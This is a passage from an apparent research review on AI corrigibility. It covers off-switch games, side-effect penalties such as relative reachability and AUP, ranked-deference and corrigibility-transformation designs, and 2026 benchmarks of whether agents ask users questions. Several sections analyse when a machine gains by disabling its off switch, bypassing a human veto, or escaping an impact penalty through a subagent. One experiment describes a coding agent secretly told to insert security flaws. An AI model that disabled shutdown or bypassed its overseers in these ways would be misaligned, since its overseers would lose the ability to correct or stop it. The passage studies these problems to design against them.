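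Freedman and Gleave point out that a machine that asks less may still value people's opinions and stop when told to. They leave open whether such a machine counts as deferential. Because answering questions takes Alice's attention, Rob has a reason not to invite a veto, but no reason to ignore one she gives unprompted. However, she can give one only if she notices what Rob is doing, and watching him also takes her attention.

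### When the machine stops learning

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to every source of evidence. In the exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, he describes a machine that keeps learning about human values until more information would no longer be worth what it takes to get it.

For example, suppose Rob has studied Alice's records and knows that 2% of its conclusions are wrong. Another round of study would halve the error rate to 1%, which is worth 26 × 0.01 = 0.26 points. If doing the round subtracts 0.3 points, Rob stops.

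One might expect Rob to turn to Alice for help with the remaining 2%. Suppose her verdict is wrong 5% of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with Rob's:

| Rob's study | Alice's verdict | Expected utility of booking | What Rob does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the hotel | Approves | 30.0 | Books |
| Favours the hotel | Refuses | 19.7 | Books |
| Is against the hotel | Approves | −1.6 | Doesn't book |
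| Is against the hotel | Refuses | −19.9 | Doesn't book |

Rob does the same thing whatever she says, so her answer is worth nothing to it, even if asking carries no penalty. If Rob had stopped at an error rate of 4%, her approval would have overturned a conclusion against the hotel, and her answer would have been worth about 0.3 points. So Rob has no reason to consult her once it is reliable enough that her answer can't change its decision.

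Defenders of assistance games have replied that a machine with a long future would study for a very long time before it stopped. Suppose it has a billion years in which to benefit people, and the benefits arrive evenly over that time. Spending a thousand years to learn one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, uses up a millionth of the total. If the answer has probability p of doubling the value of everything that follows, the delay is worthwhile when

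(1 − 1/1,000,000) × (1 + p) > 1

This holds when p is more than about one in a million. The arithmetic is correct, and it suggests that such a machine would not stop while any important, answerable question about human values remained open.

For a task that lasts only eight hours, a one in a million chance of doubling its value justifies a delay of about 0.03 seconds. An hour of study is justified only if that chance is more than one in seven. A machine that books hotels or fixes software therefore has to act on much rougher knowledge of what people want than one planning for the next billion years.

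The calculation also treats a benefit as equally valuable whenever it arrives. If benefits lose 1% of their value with each year of delay, they lose half of it in about 70 years, so waiting longer than that would not be worth it even if the wait were certain to double the benefit. People alive now would probably not want to wait a thousand years for help. The machine could avoid some of this loss by helping in uncontroversial ways while it studied.

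Patience does not favour deference in particular. A machine with time for a thousand years of study also has time to wait for Alice to answer a question, so over a billion years both c and q become negligible. The formula then reduces to whether e is larger than d, and the machine uses whichever source is more accurate. Harm can become negligible in the same way. An unwelcome brain scan that ruined one day for everyone alive would do very little harm compared with the benefit of a billion years of better decisions. The ordinary drawbacks of studying people can keep a machine asking when its task is short and little depends on the answer, but they give much less protection against a machine with long-term plans.

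### Whether current agents ask, search or guess

Most of today's AI agents are language models that can use software tools. Nobody builds them to calculate the value of information about their users, but they face a similar choice when instructions are incomplete. Several 2026 experiments measured how often they asked, but not whether they would have accepted a refusal.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran five models on 48 computer tasks. They ran each model in four harnesses, a harness being the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. They wrote one complete version of each task and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The goal is what the user wants, the context includes such things as which files to use, and the constraints are what the agent must not do. The average results for missing information,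 over 2,880 runs in each row, were:

| What was missing | Runs in which the agent asked | Tokens used | Task finished | Finished within the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 106,900 | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 31.8% | 119,500 | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context | 15.6% | 166,000 | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 4.9% | 138,100 | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents asked questions most often when they didn't know the goal, though they still asked none in about two thirds of those runs. When the context was missing, they used the most tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, which give a rough measure of effort), probably because they were searching through possible sources. When the constraints were missing, they seldom asked, and they finished the task about as often as usual but broke the rules.

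The zero in the last row is partly due to the design of the test, which held agents to rules that nobody had told them. An agent with no hint of a rule has little reason to ask about it, just as a Rob that has never thought about privacy counts no harm in reading bank statements. But even when the constraints were ambiguous, which gave agents a hint, they asked in only 5.8% of runs. This low rate matters for deference because people use constraints to say what they don't want an agent to do.

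Huang and colleagues also estimated the results if every agent that asked had received the complete instructions. When the goal was missing, the share of runs that finished within the constraints would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, it would have risen only from zero to 3.2%, because so few agents asked. How often a model asked also depended greatly on its harness. One DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of incomplete tasks in a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% in another called OpenClaw.

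Pu and colleagues tested whether it matters how much a question seems to burden the user. They removed information from tasks, gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, and varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy that user was. Over 300 trials, it asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Its average score rose by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user's help and by 16.7 with the busy user's. The busy user's answers added about 0.13 points each, while the 142 extra questions to the waiting user added about 0.06 points each. The agent seems to have kept its more useful questions when asking was a greater burden, much as the theory would predict, although the instructions had also told it which questions to keep.

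Without such instructions, models differed widely in how often they asked. On software repair tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials, and being able to ask raised the share of tasks it solved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of trials and solved 79% of the tasks whether or not it could ask. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent could often work out the missing information from the code, so not asking wasn't always a mistake.

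How often a model asks questions also depends on the experiment. On office tasks in a simulated company, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports rates of 52%, 23% and 0% for the same models on tasks from the same simulated company. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their work, so the user had no say in what they did before then.

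An agent does not always learn what its user wants by searching. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave vague research questions to three agents that search the web and write long reports. The agents often failed to notice that information was missing, and when they did notice, they often carried on without asking. When the question was vague, they searched more widely and found more new documents, but their search terms drew less on the user's question and more on what the models had absorbed in training. Their reports matched the users' needs less well, though the cited sources supported their claims about as well. The agents researched the subject when they needed to find out about the user, and they filled in what they didn't know about the user from something like a prior.

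Training can make agents ask more questions. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training an agent to ask based on how valuable the answer is likely to be. The agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, more than any of the methods it was compared with. It judged correctly whether a question was needed in about 84% of all cases, vague or clear.

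## Penalties for side effects and designs that rank obedience first

Rob gives up a way of studying Alice only if Rob already believes it would make her worse off. Designers might want a restraint that works whatever the machine believes about people. One candidate is a side-effect penalty, which lowers the machine's score when it makes large changes to the world. This might keep a machine from disabling its off switch even after it has learned all it can about human values.

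### How a penalty works

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build such a penalty from a baseline, a measure of deviation and a weight. At each step, the machine receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world, s′ is the baseline state it is compared with, d measures the size of the difference, and β is the penalty's weight. A suitable weight still allows intended effects. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Breaking either is irreversible, so the penalty has to outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the much larger reward for the omelette.

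One baseline is the machine's starting state, but this can penalize the machine for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. Robots with this baseline took the sushi off the belt because it couldn't be restored once eaten. Another baseline is the world as it would be if the machine had never acted. A robot with this baseline earned points for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back on because it would have broken if the robot had never acted. A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and it produced neither problem.

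Krakovna and colleagues' measure of deviation is relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be how easily the machine can get from state x to state y. It equals 1 if the machine is already there and shrinks with every step the journey takes. The deviation is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max{R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0}

The sum runs over all N possible states y, so d is the average loss of reachability. Breaking one vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases puts far more states out of reach. A simpler measure, based only on how easily the machine could return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

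Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a list of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is how well the machine could achieve goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing and λ for the weight, the machine maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

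The idea is that a machine that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down. In one test, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

Relative reachability counts only losses of ability, while AUP also counts gains. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. A machine that escapes shutdown can do more afterwards than one that is switched off, and a measure that counts only losses would miss this gain.

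### The off-switch test

Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares. The machine earned one point for reaching a goal square, but it would be shut down before getting there unless it disabled its off switch within two time steps. The best result was for the machine to accept shutdown and score nothing.

| Version | Compared with | Counts | Left the switch alone |
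|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | – | No |
| Relative reachability | Never having acted | Losses | No |
| AUP | Doing nothing now and for several steps after | Gains and losses | Yes |
| AUP | Never having acted | Gains and losses | Yes |
| AUP | The starting state | Gains and losses | No |
| AUP | Doing nothing now and for several steps after | Losses | No |
| AUP | Doing nothing for one step | Gains and losses | No |

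The last version failed because a machine that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch in the next. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is worth one point a step, and each step counts for 0.996 times the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250 points. Disabling the switch changes that value by only one point compared with idling for one step, but by 250 compared with being off. The successful stepwise version simulates further idle steps after each option, so the comparison includes the shutdown.

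Krakovna and colleagues ran the same test and agreed that counting gains was decisive when the baseline was never having acted. With that baseline, a version of relative reachability that counted gains as well as losses left the switch alone. Their results differed for the starting-state baseline, under which all their machines left the switch alone. They think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. The weight given to the penalty may explain why the results differed. Krakovna and colleagues picked the best-performing weight for each penalty from a range of 0.1 to 300, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 and found that their starting-state version behaved well only at weights above 1.

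But an AUP machine never finishes its task in these tests when the penalty weight, λ, is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which leaves the machine unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so finishing is worth 1 − λ. At a weight of 0.67, finishing is worth 0.33, so a penalty of more than about a third of a point is enough to deter the machine from disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues also found that the results for the never-acted baseline did not carry over to another gridworld, where interruption left the machine stuck instead of ending the episode.

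### Results in larger settings

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. On one task, the machine earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an unpenalised machine. On another, the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects. As the researchers raised the penalty's weight, the machine became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. They measured side effects by damage to patterns of green cells, so the experiments provide no evidence about shutdown.

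Progress on general penalties has been slow since then. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the early results promising but noted that important problems remained unsolved. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described the methods as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, largely because the machine must be able to observe the state of the world.

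*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applied a narrower penalty to language-model agents that could do favours for one another at the expense of an absent team. Penalising favours that harmed that team cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the agents asking for help succeeded less often. The researchers had to name the harm in advance, which a general penalty is meant to avoid.

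### Watching, scanning, disabling and complying

Neither Krakovna's team nor Turner's tested machines that study people, but their formulas imply how the penalties would treat them. With stepwise inaction as the baseline and simulated idle steps afterwards, the results are:

| Action | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Watching quietly | None | Little or none |
| Scanning people invasively | High if the scan does lasting damage | The same, plus a penalty for any power gained |
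| Disabling the switch | None | High if shutdown is near, low if it is distant |
| Letting people switch it off | None | None |
| Switching itself off when told to | High | High |

A machine that watches Alice from where it stands is doing nothing, so its penalty is zero by definition. Reading a copy of her old emails changes very little outside the machine but gives it new knowledge. *Towards a New Impact Measure* presents AUP as a way to discourage a machine from improving itself and acquiring resources, so one might expect new knowledge to count as a gain in ability.

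AUP penalises learning only if it helps with the auxiliary goals. The gridworld machines could see everything, so they had nothing to learn. A comment on *Subagents and impact measures* points out that in the real world, a machine would limit changes in its beliefs about what it can achieve. AUP would penalise it for learning Alice's passwords, which would raise its estimate of what it could do, but hardly for learning that she prefers cheap hotels, since that would be of little help with a random list of goals.

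Even useful knowledge may have little effect on AUP's penalty if the machine could acquire it later. Rob could still open the emails after several idle steps, so reading them now only saves some time. With the extra simulated steps, AUP detects a shutdown, because the machine can't undo it, but not a delay in reading.

Designers could add "predict what Alice will choose" to the auxiliary goals. The penalty would then discourage the machine from spying on Alice, but also from asking her questions, because both would improve its ability to predict her choices. To prevent only the spying, designers would have to keep the evidence out of the machine's reach.

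Invasive scanning that injures people receives a high penalty because injuries close off many possible futures. A harmless scan by microscopic machines would close off almost none. AUP might penalise building the equipment, but neither formula includes Alice's objection to the scan.

The penalty for disabling the switch depends on when people are likely to use it. In the earlier example, a machine with a one in five chance of being stopped too soon gained 0.06 by disabling its switch. Suppose that all its auxiliary goals have zero value once it is off. Waiting leaves it with 0.8 of its abilities on average, while disabling the switch keeps all of them, a change of 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. A penalty weight above 0.24 would then be enough to deter it from disabling the switch. But if the shutdown would come after the last simulated step, there is no penalty, so a machine that expects to disagree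 with people in ten years could disable its switch now.

Whether complying with shutdown counts as a side effect depends on what happens if the machine does nothing. If people can cut the power themselves, an idle machine ends up off, so it gets no penalty for letting them. Turner and colleagues wanted a machine like this, which accepts shutdown without seeking it. But in Freedman and Gleave's game, people can only order the machine to switch itself off. An idle machine stays on, so ignoring the order brings no penalty, while obeying it brings a very high one because it destroys all the machine's abilities.

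Designers could choose a different baseline, such as "does what people have told it to do", but that would build obedience into the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a self-driving car on a winding road. The car would crash if it did nothing, so with inaction as the baseline, it could spill coffee all over its seats without penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) treats the baseline as what happens by default, not as a safe course of action, and leaves the choice of baseline to later work.

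A machine may also be able to get around the penalty by building a second machine. According to *Subagents and impact measures*, it could gain power through the second machine that a measure of its own abilities would miss. The essay concludes that this largely defeats AUP's attempt to limit power, but not relative reachability's attempt to preserve options.

### When the stakes outweigh the penalty

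If the gain from disabling the switch in the example were 60 points instead of 0.06, a thousand times larger, the penalty's weight would have to exceed 240. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward and the weight by the same number leaves the machine's best policy unchanged. If only the reward grows, the penalty matters less. Designers therefore have to know roughly how much the machine could ever gain by breaking the rules.

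Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, work out how large a weight would outweigh any gain. Let U be the value of an action to the machine, Δ its penalty before weighting, and a₀ the cautious default. The weight must be at least the largest value, over all situations and actions, of

(U(a) − U(a₀)) / Δ(a)

This weight is finite if there are finitely many situations and actions and every action except the default has some penalty. Quiet observation breaks the second condition because its penalty is zero, and zero times any weight is still zero. A machine with a weight this high always takes the default action, which makes it safe but useless. To rule out only harmful actions, the weight must be at least the largest possible gain divided by the smallest penalty on a harmful action. The machine can then still do useful work, but only if the measure reliably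 separates harmful actions from harmless ones.

Overman and Bayati's method raises the weight after each harmful outcome and lowers it after harmless ones, instead of fixing it in advance. It measures deviation by how much the scores of several weaker overseers change. They tested it on a coding agent that had secret instructions to insert a security flaw into its most thorough solution about half the time. With a target of 5%, flawed code got through in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55.0% when the weight was zero, but the share of tasks solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%. They warn that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It could not be relied on to protect an off switch, because if a machine disabled the switch, there might be nobody able to adjust the weight afterwards.

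### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's design, which came up earlier as an answer to the problem of private information, rewards deference directly. The machine has five utilities, ranked in this order:

| Rank | What the utility rewards |
|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting for approval instead of acting or switching itself off |
| 2 | Leaving the off switch as usable as it would otherwise have been |
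| 3 | Saying only true things |
| 4 | Having little impact, by a version of AUP that works with uncertain beliefs |
| 5 | Doing the task well |

The machine maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅. Large gaps between the weights ensure that it never trades deference for success at the task. If B is the largest value the task can have, positive or negative, one of the conditions is

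α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B × α₅

Acting without approval lowers the first utility from 1 to −1, a loss of 2α₁. The condition requires this loss to be larger than the most the agent could gain in return, which is 2α₃ from lying, plus α₄ from ignoring its impact, plus 2B × α₅ from the task.

In the hotel case, B is 60. Suppose the smallest impact Rob must avoid counts as 0.1 and the task has a weight of 1. Nayebi's conditions then require a weight above 1,200 for low impact and above 1,860 for deference. These weights grow in proportion to B, so this design also needs a limit on the stakes. But designers can impose one by capping the task reward when they build the machine.

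Nayebi proves that in a single round, a machine with these utilities always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has as little impact as it can. The proof holds for any pattern of private information and any rate of human error. The machine waits even when it has nothing left to learn, because waiting earns the same reward when it already knows what people will say. Reading Alice's records without permission would count as acting without approval, but Rob could still learn by watching while it waits.

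Nayebi's 2025 version measured impact against a baseline world in which nothing changed. The 2026 version's baseline is how the world would have gone on if the machine had done nothing at that step, so the machine isn't penalized for what other people do.

The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. Nayebi bounds the chance of a failure when the machine has learned its utilities imperfectly, but the bound requires one of the margins between the ranks to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weights, where γ is how much the machine values the next round compared with this one. That margin is smaller than α₄ and the combined weights are more than 4.5 × α₄, so γ must be below 0.1. Even then, the bound multiplies the machine's errors by more than a billion over ten rounds. A more far-sighted machine with these utilities might still defer, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

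Deference also doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that a machine can be fully obedient and do harm on average, or be beneficial and disobedient. He shows that this design does no harm on average in a single round if people stop the machine whenever their evidence favors stopping, and if shutdown itself isn't harmful on average.

### Rewarding the machine as if it could refuse

A machine that obeys stop orders, like the one hard-coded to obey in Carey's game, may still act to prevent them from being given. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) addresses this by changing how designers calculate the machine's reward. The method turns a goal into a corrigible one, which gives the machine no reason to avoid legitimate changes to its goal, including shutdown.

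Designers first give the machine a free and effective way to reject any such change. A machine that can refuse for free has no reason to spend anything on disabling switches or deceiving people. They then reward each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the machine refused, whether or not it does refuse, and add a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

New reward = Q(action, refusing changes) + δ if the machine accepts changes

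Q is the predicted long-run value under the original goal. The machine maximizes only its reward for the present step, but it can still plan well because that reward includes Q.

Suppose a task is worth 40 points, people will stop it half the time if they can, unplugging the switch costs 2 points, and δ is 1:

| Action | Changes to its goal | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | Refuse | 40 | 40 |
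| Do the task | Accept | 20 | 41 |
| Unplug the switch, then do the task | Refuse | 38 | 38 |
| Unplug the switch, then do the task | Accept | 38 | 39 |

Both goals favour doing the task, but the original goal also favours refusing to stop, while the transformed goal favours accepting an order to stop. The bonus can be tiny whatever the stakes, because the machine no longer loses anything by accepting, but a side-effect penalty has to outweigh everything the machine would gain by resisting.

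Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include avoiding change for its own sake. The machine also performs as well as before until a change arrives, provided that its environment responds to it the same way whichever goal it has. An inaccurate prediction can make the machine worse at its task, but it doesn't weaken the incentive to accept, because the same prediction appears whether the machine accepts or refuses. The method strictly discourages interference with legitimate orders only if interfering has some downside for the machine. An extension covers any new machines that the machine builds, if designers can identify which actions would create disobedient ones.

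Hudson tried the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the machine could disable both legitimate and illegitimate shutdown signals on its way to a goal. The transformed machine usually disabled only the illegitimate ones, while machines hard-coded to accept legitimate orders, or rewarded for receiving them, almost never did. In the second gridworld, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a new goal. A large reward for being changed worked fairly well there, but machines with that reward often passed over nearby ripe fruit to trigger the change.

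### What these designs give up

In the off-switch game, the machine defers more to people who know what they want than to people who don't. Nayebi's ranking, which puts obedience first, removes this distinction, so a self-driving car that followed it would wait for its toddler passenger's approval. If Alice is wrong 5% of the time, the confident Rob loses 1.55 points per booking by always deferring to her.

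Accepting that loss protects against a bad prior. If Alice's utility really ranges from −40 to 60, deferring to her gains 6.7 points compared with booking at once. Always deferring is better on average if there is more than about a 19% chance that Rob has made this particular mistake. An uncertain machine can't make this comparison properly, because it would have to use the prior that is in doubt.

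Ranking deference first also burdens people with constant questions again, because the machine is supposed to wait for approval before every action. Designers must also define what counts as approval, a working switch and a true statement, whereas in the off-switch game the machine lets people switch it off because its goal is to serve them.

Hudson's method doesn't require the machine to ask before acting. With a fixed goal of booking good hotels, a transformed Rob would book at once and let Alice stop it if she noticed in time. Hudson acknowledges that a machine could do permanent damage before anyone corrects it, and that people may not know what to change its goal to. Designers could instead apply the transformation to the goal of serving Alice's values, which Rob is uncertain about. Rob would then accept shutdown however much it had learned about Alice, but it would ask her before acting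 only when it thought her answer was worth having.

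## What the agent cannot learn, or is kept from learning

A machine whose designers rank obedience first will obey no matter how much it knows. Without that ranking, its reason to obey depends on some doubt about human values that it can't settle alone. Designers might try to preserve that doubt by giving the machine a prior under which no observation could reveal what people value. Arbital's page on fully updated deference argues that this approach defeats itself.

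### Informative or useless

In the earlier example, people left to themselves would reach an outcome worth 0.6 whether they wanted blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. To do that, they have to act differently depending on what they want, making staples if they want staples and paperclips if they want paperclips. A machine that watches them can therefore work out what they want.

Suppose instead that people would do the same thing under all three theories, so that watching them reveals nothing. If h is the one outcome they would reach, shutting down is worth no more than carrying on:

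Σ P(i) × Ui(h) ≤ max Σ P(i) × Ui(x)

This holds because h is one of the outcomes x that the machine could bring about. A machine more capable than people could probably find something better than h. If people's behaviour were unrelated to the true theory, the machine would have no reason to leave matters to them.

Whatever makes people worth deferring to also gives the machine something to learn from. But this argument assumes that the machine can observe or predict people's choices before it gives up control, which may not be possible for some choices.

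For example, Alice may have no opinion about a hotel in a converted lighthouse until she sees the pictures. Until then, Rob can't find her verdict in her records, but Rob might predict it. Suppose her verdicts are right 95% of the time and Rob, with the original prior, predicts them correctly 90% of the time. Acting on the prediction is right in 86% of cases and worth 14.4 points, compared with 16.7 for asking her. If Rob predicts 99% of them correctly, the advantage of asking falls from 2.3 points to 0.2.

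Even when Rob can't predict Alice's verdict, that is only a reason to show her the pictures, because Rob can listen to her answer without promising to abide by it. But the promise could change her answer, since people may think harder when their answer settles the matter. If Alice is wrong 5% of the time when she decides but 15% of the time when Rob merely wants her opinion, letting her decide is worth 16.7 and asking her advice is worth 14.1, so Rob gains by giving her the last word. This is a gap in Arbital's dilemma, because Rob can get the better answer only by handing over the decision. The confident Rob, however, would still rather book at once.

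Alice may also know facts that Rob doesn't, such as a friend's offer of a spare room. If she can tell Rob these facts, Rob can take them into account and decide alone. Her knowledge therefore gives Rob a reason to defer only while she can't fully share it.

### Garbled signals

*The Off-Switch Game* assumed that the human knew everything the machine did. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Andrew Garber and colleagues drop that assumption. The state of the world is random, and the human and the machine each receive a signal about it before playing the off-switch game. Garber and colleagues assume that the two follow whichever pair of strategies has the highest expected payoff.

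One signal is a garbled version of another if it could have been produced by adding noise to the other, as a blurred photocopy is made from a page. If s is the state, h the human's signal and m the machine's, the machine's signal is garbled when

P(m | s, h) = P(m | h)

If one signal is a garbled version of another, anyone who has the original learns nothing more about the state from the garbled one. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine's signal is a garbled version of the human's, some optimal pair of strategies has the machine always wait. If the human's signal is a garbled version of the machine's, some optimal pair has the machine never wait. In both cases the better-informed player can decide alone, because the other could never correct a mistake. This holds even if neither player knows the whole state.

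When each player knows something the other doesn't, neither result applies. In the File Deletion game, Alice wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has a piece of code that suits either the older version (legacy code) or the newer one (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero. Running it is worth:

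| Alice's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, Alice refuses on version 1.0, because the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, because it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once and waits for Alice only when the code is modern. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Asking her about legacy code would be worse than useless, since she would refuse it on the system where it works and approve it on the system where it fails. Once she knows the assistant's strategy, she can also tell whether the code is modern or legacy by whether the assistant asks her.

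### Studying people and studying the world

In this game, Alice's operating system can stand for anything she knows and the machine doesn't, including her tastes. The payoffs then show how different kinds of study affect deference:

| What the machine has found out | Payoff if it always waits | Payoff of the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Alice's version | 1 | 1 |
| The type of code | 1 | 1.75 |
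| Both | 1 | 2 |

A machine that studies only Alice and learns only what she already knows gains nothing by bypassing her, because its information is a garbled version of hers, as in the original off-switch game. Once it has learned everything she knows, it also gains nothing by waiting, so a small drawback to asking, or a small chance that she errs, would make bypassing her the better choice. A machine that studies the code has a reason to bypass her even though she is rational and asking has no drawback.

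Deference fares worst when the machine does both kinds of study, because it then knows both facts and can run compatible code and drop the rest without asking Alice. It could also propose only compatible code and have Alice approve everything, but her veto would then be a formality. An advanced machine that has read her records and understands its own plans far better than she does is close to this position.

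The benign result for studying people holds only if Alice knows her own values. If a brain scan revealed that she would regret a trip she is now eager to take, the machine would have learned something about her that she didn't know. Its information would no longer be a garbled version of hers, and it could have the same reason to bypass her that the machine that studied the code had.

### Why more information can reduce deference

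To show how a machine can defer less to better-informed people, Garber and colleagues use an example with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| Alice's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If Alice can see only the first digit, she refuses whenever it is 1, because either type of code then does harm on average. The assistant's best plan is always to wait for her decision, which is worth 1. If she can see the whole number, she can refuse on version 1.0 and approve on 1.1, which raises the value of always waiting to 7/6. But her refusal on 1.0 helps only with code B, where it avoids a loss of 5; with code A it forgoes a gain of 1. The assistant can get 4/3 by running code A without asking her and waiting only on code B, so her extra knowledge leads it to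 defer to her less.

Keeping information from the machine can backfire in a similar way. In another example, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a program, which helps a novice programmer more than an expert:

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

Only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. An assistant that can see how many bugs there are waits for her approval if there are few or some, and goes ahead if there are many. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" waits only when there are few. Otherwise, acting is right in three of the four possible combinations of skill and bug count, and if the assistant waited and only novices approved, the expert with many bugs would miss a gain of 2. The less-informed assistant therefore overrides the expert with some bugs, whom the better-informed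 assistant would have consulted.

Communication doesn't always help either, because its effect on human control depends largely on which way the information flows. If the machine can tell Alice everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to her. In the File Deletion game, it would only need to name the type of code to raise the payoff of always waiting from 1 to 2. But if Alice can tell the machine everything instead, the machine can decide every case alone and get the same payoff of 2.

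With limited communication, adding a message can reduce deference. In one example, the machine makes one of three findings, two of which are rare. If it can't send any messages, its best plan is always to wait. If it can send two, it can use them to tell Alice which rare finding it has made, and act alone on the common one. When each rare finding has a probability of 1%, it then consults her only 2% of the time. A third message would make always waiting best again. (With the published payoffs, always waiting does equally well in the two-message case, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie.)

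These effects can occur even when Alice ignores what the machine's question reveals and decides only on her own information, a case Garber and colleagues also consider. The machine may still defer less when she knows more. Making her better informed can even lower the shared payoff, so a machine that could choose what she sees might have a reason to show her less.

All these examples involve a single round with a rational human and free feedback, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also note that the model's payoff may not capture everything people care about. Alice could therefore object to a plan that bypasses her even when it is optimal in the game.

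### When asking doesn't work as a warning

Private knowledge about the world can also stop a machine from asking, even when it knows its plan is harmful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing and the load will probably fall. The operator on the floor can't see this, but only she knows how she weighs speed against safety.

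The model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI chooses between acting and asking while a human chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. Tong adds private information on both sides. Carrying out the plan is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The plan looks worthwhile to her on average:

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

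She therefore trusts the robot and wouldn't intervene even if it asked, because she would step in only if she thought a hazard was more than 34% likely. Asking would lose 100 points and change nothing, so the robot pulls down the load without asking.

If the robot and the operator both understood a question to mean that the robot had found a hazard, she would stop it. The robot is only 50% sure that she has the preferences that make the accident so bad, but asking whenever it found a hazard would still gain an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points per proposal. Tong shows that this understanding could develop over repeated rounds, either because the operator learns from the outcomes she sees or because the robot asks now so that she takes its questions more seriously next time.

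The robot in this model can only carry out the plan or ask, and a robot that could drop the plan would do so. But the example shows that a veto may be useless even when the machine and the human want the same thing, if the human doesn't know what the machine's question means. Studying the operator more closely wouldn't fix that, because the robot could know her preferences exactly and still be unable to get her to look at the shelf.

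### What past choices leave open

A machine that studies people may still have some doubt about their values when it stops, either because no evidence could settle the matter or because more evidence isn't worth the trouble. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the robot learns from a person's past choices with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. In one example, the curve represents how much someone likes a risotto made with different amounts of butter. Each choice between two recipes rules out some of the curves.

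Choices of this kind reveal the order of her preferences but not their strength. Someone who slightly prefers more butter and someone who would hate to have less choose the same recipe every time. The robot could therefore see every possible comparison and remain unsure how much any of them mattered to her, unless she occasionally chose by mistake and did so more often when the difference was small.

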